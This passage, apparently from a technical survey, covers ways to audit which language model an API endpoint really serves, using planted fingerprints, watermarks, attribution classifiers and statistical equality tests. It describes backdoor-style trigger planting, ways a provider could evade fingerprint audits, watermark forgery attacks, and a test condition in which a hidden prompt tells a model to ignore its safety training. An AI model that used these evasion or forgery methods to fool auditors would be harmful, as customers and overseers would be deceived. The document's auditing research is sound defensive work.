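Anyone who knows the pair can carry out the last step through an ordinary API, so the auditor needs the developer's help but not the provider's. A match is strong evidence, since an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce the planted response. *EverTracer* (2025), however, describes a variant that also requires access to the suspect model's weights.

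But running the test reveals the planted pair to the provider. Like a password, the pair stays the same from one query to the next, so the provider can store it and use a simple lookup rule to make any model pass later tests. To avoid reusing a pair, developers can plant many and use each one once.

A developer could also cheat by finding an odd response in someone else's model and claiming to have planted it. Chain&Hash, one of the designs in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), makes this harder by using a cryptographic hash function to decide which response belongs to which prompt. The function turns any text into a fixed but unpredictable value, so the developer can't pick a response to suit the claim.

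The mark also has to survive what a copier does to the model. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (removing some of the weights) and filters that block unusual prompts. In *EverTracer*'s tests, one form of instructional fingerprinting had a success rate of 0 percent on Llama 2 and Llama 3 after further fine-tuning. The researchers had planted the fingerprint with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they suggest that planting it by fine-tuning the whole model might have made it last longer.

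Triggers made of rare tokens are distinctive but easy to filter, while triggers made of ordinary words get past filters but may set off the response by accident. *CTCC* (2025) tries to avoid both problems by spreading the trigger across several turns of a conversation. *MEraser* (2025) concludes that all the designs it reviewed trade concealment against reliable verification. If the planted response fails to appear, the auditor can't tell whether the endpoint is running a different model or the original model has lost its mark.

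Zhu and colleagues point out that developers design these marks to withstand changes that an auditor may want to detect. For example, a mark that survives quantization can't show that the provider has quantized the model.

### Watermarks in the text

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, describe text watermarking as embedding statistical signals during sampling. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary. It slightly raises the scores of those favoured tokens and then samples as usual. The selection changes at each step and looks random to anyone without the key. A detector that has the key repeats the selection and counts the favoured tokens. If a text has T tokens, of which g are favoured, it calculates

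z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ at one half, a 200-token text should contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance. If it contains 130, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

The sampling software adds the watermark, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. A company that hosts someone else's published weights can leave it out, while a provider that holds the watermarking key can apply it to any model. A watermark is therefore better evidence of who had the key than of which weights produced the text. To check for one, the auditor needs the key or access to a detector run by someone who has it.

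*PASA* (2026) reports that rewording a text or replacing some of its tokens rapidly weakens watermarks that work token by token. This is a serious problem for someone tracing an essay found online, but less so for an API auditor, who gets the text directly from the endpoint. But a provider that wants to avoid the watermark can usually switch it off.

Forgery matters more to the auditor. *DualGuard* (2025) tests a defence against attackers who insert harmful content into watermarked text, which could make a developer appear responsible for it. The attack in *RLSpoofer* (2026) instead trains a model to write new text with a forged watermark. It needs only 100 pairs of human-written passages and watermarked paraphrases, with no access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works, and it performed strongly across six watermarking schemes. A provider could use a similar method to give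 a cheap model the watermark of an expensive one. Like an open beacon, these watermarks can be copied, even though detecting them requires a secret key.

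## Picking the model from a list of known models

Names, self-reports and watermarks all depend on something that a developer or provider put there deliberately. An auditor who doesn't trust them can treat the endpoint's ordinary answers as a signature and look for the known model that answers most similarly. In closed-set attribution, the auditor fixes a list of candidate models in advance and the method picks the best match from it. The procedure has five steps:

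1. Choose short questions that different models tend to answer differently.
2. Ask every known model each question several times, and store the answers as that model's profile.
3. Ask the unknown endpoint the same questions.
4. Score the endpoint's answers against every profile.
5. Rank the candidates by score and take the highest.

Parikh's version needs only one-word answers and some counting. Of his 96 questions, 95 are like "Name a color", followed by an instruction to reply with one word, and the other asks for any word. Between July and October 2026 he put each question to 94 models on OpenRouter, at a temperature of 1 and without a system prompt of his own, and kept up to eight answers per question from each model. Software reduces each reply to a single answer, such as "blue" for "A common color is blue", and merges plurals and spelling variants so that the same choice in a different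 format isn't counted as a different answer. Only 83 of the 72,192 replies were unusable.

### Turning answers into a score

The score of a candidate model m is

score(m) = Σ log [ (n_m(c,a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 V_c) ]

The sum runs over every answer a that the endpoint gave to a question c. The other symbols come from the profiles:

- n_m(c,a) is the number of times model m gave answer a to question c.
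- N_m(c) is the total number of answers to question c in model m's profile, normally eight.
- V_c is the number of different answers that all the models together gave to question c, plus one.

The fraction estimates the probability that model m would give that answer. Without the added 0.1, an answer missing from a model's profile would have a probability of zero, and a single such answer would eliminate the model. Eight samples are far too few to justify eliminating a model this way. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which treats the answers as independent. This method is a naive Bayes classifier.

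Suppose model A answered "sparrow" to "Name a bird" six times out of eight, model B did so once out of eight, and V is 10. The denominator is 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 for both models, so the estimated probability of "sparrow" is 6.1/9 (about 68 percent) for A and 1.1/9 (about 12 percent) for B. If the endpoint answers "sparrow", A gains ln(6.1/1.1), or about 1.7 nats (natural-log units), on B, because the answer is about five and a half times as probable under A. One answer is weak evidence, but the gains add up over dozens of questions.

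Language models give very similar answers to such questions, but Parikh's method works because a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. For example, most models answer "lavender" when asked for a smell, but one that answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, tends to give that answer again.

Under this formula, an unusual answer can be much stronger evidence than a popular one. If A gave the popular answer eight times out of eight and B seven times, getting that answer from the endpoint favours A by only ln(8.1/7.1), about 0.13 nats. If A gave an unusual answer once and B never did, getting that answer favours A by ln(1.1/0.1), about 2.4 nats, which is more than the six-to-one split over "sparrow" contributed.

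Parikh compared his score with two simpler ones on the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times. With forty answers from the unknown model, his score identified it 92 percent of the time. Counting how often the answers matched each candidate's most common answer was right 76 percent of the time, because it ignores the occasional answers that separate models best. Comparing whole answer distributions, as Bruckner does, was right 65 percent of the time. This comparison is unfair to Bruckner's own test, which collects 15 or 30 answers to each question, because one or two answers are too few to estimate a distribution. Raising the constant added to each count from 0.1 to 1 lowered the accuracy of Parikh's score by about five points, probably because it shrinks the difference between an answer seen once and one never seen from 2.4 nats to 0.7.

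### How many questions it takes

To measure accuracy, Parikh held back two of each model's eight answers at a time, built the profiles from the other six, and tested the held-back answers against them. Random guessing among the 94 models would be right 1.1 percent of the time.

| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Right family, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
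| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

The total number of answers matters most. Asking forty questions once works slightly better than asking twenty questions twice. With few answers, most wrong guesses are models from a different family, while with all 96 questions the only remaining mistakes are between models in the same family.

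The figures in the table come from randomly drawn questions, but an auditor can do better by choosing them. Parikh's software built a set one question at a time, always adding the one that most raised the probability given to the true model. It chose questions using half of each model's answers, and he tested the choice on the other half. With two answers to each question, ten selected questions identified the model 81.1 percent of the time, against 67.5 percent for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the advantage shrank to about four percentage points. When he swapped the two halves, only four of the first ten questions selected were the same (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile), so many questions evidently carry much the same information. Parikh expects the selection to help less with other models because it was tailored to these 94.

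The answers he held back came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could make the method look more accurate than it is. But it did about as well on fresh answers. When he questioned 14 of the models again on a later day, asking 31 questions twice each, he identified them 98 percent of the time. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

He also ran a blinded test on a second host, DeepInfra. He queried ten of the listed models under random code names and recorded the method's guesses before checking which model each name stood for. Using all the questions, the method identified all ten models, though with so few models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 69 to 100 percent. Using only the best twenty questions, it identified eight. In one of the two misses, the true model came second by 0.3 nats over forty answers, which is nearly a tie. In the other,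 it came third, 5.9 nats behind.

The two hosts were not entirely independent. DeepInfra is one of the providers OpenRouter passes calls to, and Parikh did not record which provider answered when he built the profiles, so some of the reference answers may have come from DeepInfra.

### Other things to ask for

The general approach predates one-word questions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) adapted it from network security, where tools identify a computer's operating system by sending it unusual messages and looking up the replies in a database. *LLMmap* uses eight queries, written by hand or with a chatbot's help. Some are questions about the model itself, such as how large its training set is. The answer may be false, but each model tends to give a distinctive one. A small neural network learned to recognise 42 models from their replies, using 75 configurations of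 each, and was tested with system prompts it had not met in training. It identified the model correctly 95.3 percent of the time with eight queries and about 90 percent with three. Its accuracy was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at 84 percent, because it mostly confused that model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

LLMmap has done much worse in other researchers' tests. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested it on services whose system prompts, many over a thousand characters long, were for jobs such as planning events or writing cold emails. When its reference answers were collected under one general system prompt, LLMmap ranked the right model first among 27 candidates 36.6 percent of the time. That rose to 57.4 percent when the reference answers were collected under many other system prompts and there were only 12 candidates. The shorter list explains some of that improvement, but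 reference conditions that resemble the endpoint's would also help.

Their own method, AdaptPrint, tries to get around the hidden system prompt by starting from the endpoint's own replies. An auxiliary model writes a question suited to the service, so a medical assistant gets a medical question. The method then makes three comparisons:

- It asks every candidate the same question and compares the replies with the endpoint's.
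- It cuts the endpoint's reply partway through, asks every candidate to continue from there and compares the continuation with the text it cut off.
- It asks the endpoint and the candidates a follow-up question, with the first question and the endpoint's reply attached.

The reasoning behind the last two is that a long passage of the endpoint's own text will influence the next words more than a system prompt the auditor can't see. Software scores each pair of replies for similar meaning and for short runs of words they share. AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 56 to 66 percent of cases with one initial question, depending on the question, and in 80.6 percent with three. The right model was among the top five in 92.1 percent of cases.

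Bruckner's test uses much shorter replies but many more of them. Asked thirty times for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner measured how well the distance between two sets of answers separates genuine pairs (two halves of one model's answers) from impostors (halves from different models). He did not try to pick the exact model from his list of 165. A strict threshold rejects more genuine pairs, and a lenient one accepts more impostors. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, both were 7.3 percent using all forty combinations of ten tasks and four languages. This rate rose to 10.6 percent with eight combinations (about 120 queries) and 23.3 percent with one.

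*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a system that asks a model for random digits or strings of zeros and ones. It computes 179 statistics for each reply, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are, and a classifier turns them into a probability for each listed model. Like Parikh's method, IRIS adds the logarithms of these probabilities across replies. On 17 models, using strings of eight digits, accuracy rose from 68 percent with one reply to 98 percent with 32. On 45 models, it was 85 percent with eight replies and 96 percent with 48. The method needs some randomness in the sampling, because at a temperature of zero a model normally repeats the same string and further replies add no evidence.

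IRIS also estimates how many queries an audit will need before it contacts the suspect endpoint. In a pilot on known models, the error in telling two of them apart falls roughly as exp(a − I m), where m is the number of queries, I is the rate at which evidence accumulates for that pair and a is a constant fitted to the pilot. To bring the error down to a target δ, the auditor needs

m = (a − ln δ) / I

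In a made-up example where a is 0 and I is 0.5, reaching an error of 1 percent takes ten queries. Telling two closely related models apart takes more queries because I is smaller. IRIS uses cautious estimates of both values because estimates from a short pilot tend to be optimistic.

Meng and colleagues get many observations from one reply by asking the model for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen "by first instinct". Their classifier combines 944 statistics of the sequence with a small network that reads the numbers in order. It identified the right model among 51 in 92.7 percent of tests with one reply, 96.1 percent with two and 97.1 percent with four. With four replies, every error was between models from the same developer. Removing the network lowered accuracy by only 1.45 points, so most of the information is in the statistics. The researchers did not control the system prompts,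 reasoning settings or interfaces used to collect the replies, so the classifier may have learned some of those differences as well as differences between models.

Accuracy depended heavily on the length of that one reply, and was 50 percent when Meng and colleagues used only the first 32 numbers. Zhang and colleagues, however, found no steady benefit from requesting longer strings in IRIS. These findings are compatible because Meng and colleagues cut the same replies to different lengths, whereas Zhang and colleagues sent a different request for each length, and changing the request can itself change how the model chooses.

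| Method | What the auditor requests | Models on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 | 92.5% exact model |
| LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues | 8 crafted queries | 42 | 95.3% exact model |
| Bruckner | Repeated one-word answers in four languages | 165 | 7.3% equal error rate |
| IRIS, by Zhang and colleagues | 16 strings of random digits | 45 | 90% exact model |
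| Meng and colleagues | One list of 294 numbers | 51 | 92.7% exact model |
| AdaptPrint, by Li and colleagues | Three questions on the service's topic, with follow-ups | 27 | 80.6% exact model |

These results can't be ranked against one another because the tests differed. Identifying a model is harder when the list is longer or full of close relatives, and AdaptPrint was tested with long system prompts, which Parikh's main test did not include. Bruckner's figure measures a different task. Comparisons are most informative when two methods are tested on the same models. Zhang and colleagues did this with six sizes of the Qwen3 model, comparing IRIS with FLIPS, the random-word method that is also meant to recognise system prompts. The two were about equally accurate on this short list. With one reply, IRIS identified the size 92.7 percent of the time and FLIPS 92.1 percent, and with eight replies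 both were almost always right.

When these methods name a single model, they all assume that one model gave all the answers. A gateway could send most calls to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one, and the genuine model would probably still rank first. IRIS therefore has a second mode, which counts replies that would be unusual for the claimed model and checks whether there are too many. Zhang and colleagues simulated such gateways by mixing real replies from pairs of models. With 80 queries and 30 percent of the replies coming from the substitute, IRIS detected the mixture 85 percent of the time on average, and raised a false alarm on 1.7 percent of streams with no substituted replies. But those averages cover only 218 of the 272 pairs. In the other 54, too few of the substitute's replies looked unusual for the claimed model, often because the two models were closely related.

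### When the model is not on the list

If an endpoint runs a model that the auditor has never profiled, a method that must choose from a list will still pick the listed model with the highest score. Parikh says his method assigns an unlisted model to its nearest relative on the list, and he has not tested a way to reject such models.

A model's closest match sometimes comes from a different family. For each model, Bruckner found which of the others answered most similarly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, for example, was grouped with the Qwen models. Of the 163 models that had a family member on the list, 59.5 percent had a closest match from the same family, compared with 18.4 percent expected by chance. The figure rises to about 66 percent without the 17 models labeled "other", which come from unrelated developers and which no method could be expected to group.

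Results are similar for fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues tested two third-party fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, with six sampling settings for each. The list included the original model but not the fine-tunes. AdaptPrint ranked the original first in eight of the twelve cases. LLMmap did worse in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), where it ranked the true parent first for 5 of 22 derived models and among the top three for 11.

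If the endpoint serves an unlisted model and the test matches it to a listed model other than the claimed one, the auditor will be right that the endpoint is not behaving as advertised, but may accuse the provider of using a substitute it didn't use. The error is more serious when the unlisted model is related to the claimed one, such as a cheaper model distilled from it, because the claimed model may then rank first and the endpoint would pass.

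An identification method can be allowed to answer "none of these" when no listed model fits. Zhang and colleagues tested this in IRIS by leaving a random fifth of the models off the list and rejecting any endpoint for which the classifier gave no listed model a high probability. They set the threshold so that IRIS would still accept 95 percent of the listed models. With 17 models in the pool, it rejected only 26 percent of the unlisted ones, and with 45 it rejected 11 percent. A longer list makes it more likely that some listed model resembles the unlisted one. Adding models to the list therefore leaves fewer unlisted models but makes those that remain harder to detect.

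Li and colleagues considered a minimum similarity score for AdaptPrint but rejected it because scores run higher for some endpoints than for others. AdaptPrint instead accepts the top candidate only if it leads the second by a set margin. A larger margin rejects more unlisted models but also more correct identifications. With model families, the rule may wrongly reject a listed model whose near-twin is also listed, because the lead is small, or wrongly accept an unlisted model with a single close relative on the list, because the lead is large. FLIPS had similar trouble, since most of its warnings about unfamiliar instances were false.

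Detecting a substitution is easier than identifying the substitute model. In simulated gateways, IRIS still detected the mixture 78 percent of the time when Zhang and colleagues removed the substitute from the list of known models, because the detection test needs only the claimed model's usual behaviour.

### Keeping the list up to date

Lists can also go out of date when developers change their models, though the evidence suggests that profiles are stable over short periods. Parikh questioned 14 models again between a few weeks and three months after their first runs, and their most common answers were the same for 89 percent of the questions. Two halves of a single day's answers agreed on 84 percent, though each half had fewer samples, so its most common answer was less certain. Comparing only the most common answers would miss changes in the rarer ones, which contribute most to Parikh's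 score. Bruckner warns that fingerprints drift as developers update their models, but he did not measure drift over several months.

New releases are a more immediate problem. Judging by their names, about half of the 51 models that Meng and colleagues used in November 2026 are missing from the list of 94 that Parikh fixed a month earlier. The missing models include Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, so anyone using his list would have matched an endpoint running either one to some other model. LLMmap's original list, whose newest entries include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now mainly of historical interest.

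Adding a model to the list is cheap. Bruckner's whole set of questions cost an average of 21 cents per model, and in Parikh's method a new profile requires no change to the others. The classifiers in IRIS and in Meng and colleagues' method need retraining for each new model, because they learn to separate a fixed set of models. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version of LLMmap that avoids retraining by converting each model's replies into a list of numbers and storing it in a database. This version is somewhat less accurate. It recognised GPT-4o 93 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the fixed classifier. Its accuracy was 86 percent when GPT-4o was in the database but had not been used in training. AdaptPrint stores no profiles and questions every candidate afresh for each audit, at an average cost of about four cents, so its reference answers are always current.

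An auditor can collect new samples from an old model only while it is still available. Three models disappeared from OpenRouter before Parikh could collect their second set of four answers, so he had to leave them out. An auditor can keep a copy of published weights, but may be able to build a profile of a closed model only while the developer is still serving it.

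## Testing an endpoint against the one model it claims to be

A customer who pays for a particular model may only care whether the endpoint answers as that model would, not which of 94 models it resembles most. An auditor can test this by comparing the endpoint with the reference model alone, and can therefore catch a substitute that nobody has profiled.

An equality test assumes that the endpoint and the reference model draw their answers from the same distribution. Under that assumption, it calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5 or 1 percent, the test rejects the endpoint. When the test's assumptions hold, that threshold is also the false rejection rate, the probability that an endpoint serving the reference model fails. The probability of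 detecting an endpoint that differs is the test's power, which grows with the size of the difference and the number of answers. A rejection doesn't show which model is running instead, and an endpoint may pass only because the auditor collected too few answers.

### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the test that most later ones try to improve on. It works as follows:

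1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25, each asking the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia.
2. Send the prompts to both the endpoint and the reference model, at the same temperature, until each side has given about ten answers per prompt.
3. Measure how similar the answers to each prompt are, both within each side and between the two sides.
4. Combine these similarities into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
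5. Work out how often chance alone would give an MMD that large.

A function that measures the similarity of two texts is called a kernel. The kernel k that worked best simply counts the positions at which both texts have the same character or token. For a single prompt,

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(e, e′)] − 2 E[k(r, e)]

where r and r′ are two answers from the reference model, e and e′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. In words, the MMD is the similarity within the two sides minus twice the similarity between them. The test averages it over the prompts.

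Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and the only answers are "blue" and "teal". They have no letter in the same position, so a pair of answers scores 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose also that the reference model returns "blue" 80 percent of the time and the endpoint 50 percent. Two reference answers match with a probability of 0.68, two endpoint answers with a probability of 0.5, and one of each with a probability of 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. It would be zero if both returned "blue" 80 percent of the time.

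MMD estimates are rarely exactly zero, even when the two models are identical. To see how large they get by chance, the auditor pools the answers, then splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If only three of a thousand splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.003. An auditor who can sample freely from the reference model can instead compare many pairs of samples from it, which may give the test more power.

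A kernel that counts only identical answers has little to compare, because long answers seldom repeat. Comparing texts position by position avoids this problem, although two different models could in theory score zero. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the position-by-position test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models. The test was less powerful when the auditor could compare only characters, which is the usual situation because many APIs don't show how their text divides into tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, it still detected the 4-bit version and models from other developers essentially every time. It detected Llama 3.1 70B in 75 percent of cases, a watermarked version in 32 percent and the 8-bit version in 7 percent, barely above the 5 percent expected from false rejections.

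In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions of Meta's published weights. They repeated each test ten times with a threshold of 1 percent and counted an endpoint as failing if at least half the repeats rejected it. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

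Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, DeepInfra and Together each had four endpoints and no failures. Liang co-founded Together, although, according to the paper, the company did not know about the research before publication. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies serve today.

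They also don't show that any company substituted a model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied than the reference model's. In the paper's example, all three of its continuations of a book reference gave the same publisher and year. The genuine weights could produce such answers if they were run at a lower temperature than the one requested.

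### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Asking the same question ten times is wasteful, and a provider might notice. Zhu and colleagues designed a rank-based uniformity test that needs only one answer per prompt, so an auditor can send ordinary user questions without repeating any.

For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the claimed model, then scores every answer by how improbable its tokens are. At each position, the local copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score. The endpoint only needs to return text, because the local copy supplies all the probabilities.

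The endpoint's answer then gets a place among the 100 reference answers:

r = (L + U T) / m

Here L is the number of reference answers with a lower score, T is the number with the same score, m is the total (100) and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 reference answers score lower and none ties, r is 0.30.

If the endpoint runs the claimed model in the same configuration, its answer is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many prompts, the values of r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often produces tokens that are unlikely under the claimed model shifts the values towards 1, while a lower temperature shifts them towards 0.

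The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the spread is. After sorting the n values from smallest to largest, it calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i ]²

which adds up the squared distances between the sorted values and n evenly spaced points. With four prompts, those points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of about 0.02, while values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. A large enough ω² leads to rejection.

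Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD using 100 calls to the endpoint, each returning at most 30 tokens. They varied the share of calls answered by a substitute model from 0 to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over that range. Even a very good test scores below 1 on this average, and a test that rejected endpoints at random 5 percent of the time would score 0.05.

| What the provider changed | Rank test | MMD |
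|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights from 100 answers, though a change this hard to detect may not matter much to customers. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The rank test detected it after a model's first pass through 500 examples, whether these were harmless or harmful. The rank test also had the highest average power when one of five open models replaced another.

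The comparison is somewhat unfair to MMD, which had ten prompts with ten answers each, whereas Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts. But the rank test avoids one of MMD's weaknesses. On a commercial endpoint serving Mistral 7B, MMD rejected the endpoint every time and the rank test less than a fifth of the time. MMD rejected it because a space was missing at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

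The rank test needs few API calls but takes a good deal of local work, since 100 prompts require 10,000 reference answers. It also needs token probabilities from the reference model. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that this limits the test to models the auditor can run locally and APIs that return those probabilities.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

For closed models, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests factual recall. Every large model gives the correct boiling point of water, so that question can't separate them. If a compound is obscure enough, a model's answer will vary each time. The test uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently and others answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound. A consistent wrong answer is just as useful as a right one,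 because the test checks agreement with the reference model, not accuracy.

In an experiment with four models, each model repeated 84 to 93 percent of its own earlier answers to these borderline questions, while the other models matched 44 to 79 percent of them. The other models matched up to 96 percent of a model's answers about common facts. When the facts were the most obscure, a model repeated less than half of its own answers.

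An audit goes as follows:

1. The reference model proposes facts with numerical answers in subjects such as boiling points, chromosome counts and software release dates.
2. The auditor asks it about each fact several times under different settings, and keeps the questions that it answers consistently. The auditor can also drop any that a small, cheap model answers the same way.
3. The auditor asks the reference model the remaining questions again and counts how often it departs from its stored answers. This gives p₀, a cautious upper limit on the disagreement rate of an honest endpoint, set at 99 percent confidence.
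4. The auditor asks the endpoint the same questions and counts the mismatches, allowing some tolerance, such as 3 degrees for a boiling point.

If k of n usable answers are mismatches, the p-value is the chance of getting at least that many when the true rate is p₀:

p = Σ C(n, j) p₀^j (1 − p₀)^(n − j), for j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 224 questions and departed from its own answers on about three of them. That puts p₀ at roughly 4.4 percent, so an endpoint sold as Sonnet 4.6 fails if it has 16 or more mismatches. One reseller's endpoint had about 30 and failed. Another had about 12, four times as many as the reference model, and passed.

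Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 endpoints from eight model families. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. It rejected none of the 16 endpoints when they served the claimed model, and none of 28 in a later round, but with only 44 such trials the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 7 percent. The test was weaker when a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, which few providers have a reason to do. It missed 13 of 85 such pairings, because a model with more knowledge can reproduce many of the weaker model's answers.

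KBF also accepted all nine quantized endpoints in a separate trial, including some at 4 bits. This is useful to a buyer who only wants to know whether a different model is answering, particularly as KBF tolerates most of the added prompts that cause false rejections in other tests. But a customer who has paid for full precision needs a more sensitive test, such as MMD or the rank test.

KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models and the other as GLM-4.7. None of the 13 endpoints sold as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash failed. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and in 28 tests at the 5 percent level one or two genuine endpoints might fail by chance, though the cautious value of p₀ should make that less likely. Other mismatches were too large to be chance. On one platform, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with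 the reference on 48 percent of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 on 44 percent. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. Fang and colleagues say the test cannot establish why an endpoint fails.

An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting question preparation. In a separate run, preparing questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse each model's questions for every endpoint that claims to serve the same version.

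### Prompts computed from the weights

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can use them to design a question that the model will answer in a distinctive way. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) asks for a random number and adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens. An optimisation program uses the weights to adjust those tokens until the reference model reliably gives a chosen number, such as 314. Other models still answer more or less at random and seldom give that number. TRAP recognised the reference model more than 95 percent of the time after a single question, with a false match rate below 0.2 percent. A match is evidence for the claimed model, whereas passing an equality test shows only that the auditor found no difference.

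*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses similar prompts to find derived models. It puts nonsense text in front of simple questions so that the original model gives a planned wrong answer, for example that the sun rises in the north. Eight models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B gave the planned answers 18 to 58 percent of the time, and unrelated models at most 4 percent. With Mistral 7B v0.1 as the original, however, the highest rate was 70 percent, from version 0.2, which was not fine-tuned from it. Like other derivation tests, the method can therefore mistake a sibling for a derived model. As with planted marks, a match also doesn't show that the weights are unchanged. Each prompt took about an hour and a half to compute on one graphics chip.

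### Where the reference comes from

An auditor who uses a downloaded copy of the published weights as the reference still has to decide which settings to accept, because honest providers use different ones.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested how much depends on that decision. For each audit, they generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and set the threshold high enough for all of them to pass. At that threshold, neither MMD nor the rank test could detect a provider that replaced 10 percent of 200 answers. Their method, which adjusts for temperature and then counts individual answers that still look unlikely under the claimed model, detected the replacement between 33 and 100 percent of the time for the main substitutes, depending on the model and answer length.

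Even the developer's own endpoint may not match a plain copy of its published weights. Qwen's developer, for example, applies a presence penalty on its endpoint, a setting that discourages the model from reusing tokens. Mei and colleagues' test flagged that endpoint in 27 percent of audits of short answers when the acceptable configurations excluded such penalties, and in 3.5 percent when they included them. Bruckner sets his threshold from distances measured across many models, so he does not have to choose a single reference deployment.

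For a closed model, the reference endpoint may belong to an authorised cloud company instead of the developer. Fang and colleagues reached all their reference models through OpenRouter and fixed the provider for each, using Amazon for Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who does the same relies on OpenRouter to pass the calls on correctly, on Amazon to serve the right model, and on Anthropic to have supplied it. Fang and colleagues assume that the suspect reseller can't control the reference endpoint, and Zhang and colleagues assume for IRIS that the reference endpoint serves the model faithfully.

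The endpoint and the reference model must also answer under the same conditions, including the same preceding conversation. When Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked a Gemma model for a random digit, it returned 3 in 94 percent of new conversations but 7 in 77 percent of long ones. An MMD test that compared long conversations with new ones wrongly rejected each of nine genuine models in at least 55 percent of trials.

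Tian's remedy, LINEUP, adapts the rank test to closed models. At each turn, the auditor sends the whole conversation so far to the official endpoint m times and ranks the suspect endpoint's reply among the m official ones. The ranking can use any measure of how much a text resembles the claimed model's output, so it no longer requires token probabilities. This works because a reply that does come from the claimed model is equally likely to take any rank.

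A few official replies can't give strong evidence in a single turn. With m replies and a threshold of α, the chance of detecting a substitute in one turn is at most (m + 1)α, which is 25 percent for four replies at 5 percent. LINEUP therefore combines the ranks u from several turns into the statistic −2 Σ ln u, which is large when the suspect's replies repeatedly rank near the bottom. On two closed models, LINEUP detected 81 percent of substitutions and falsely rejected 5.6 percent of honest sessions, using four turns with 16 official replies. The official replies cost about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

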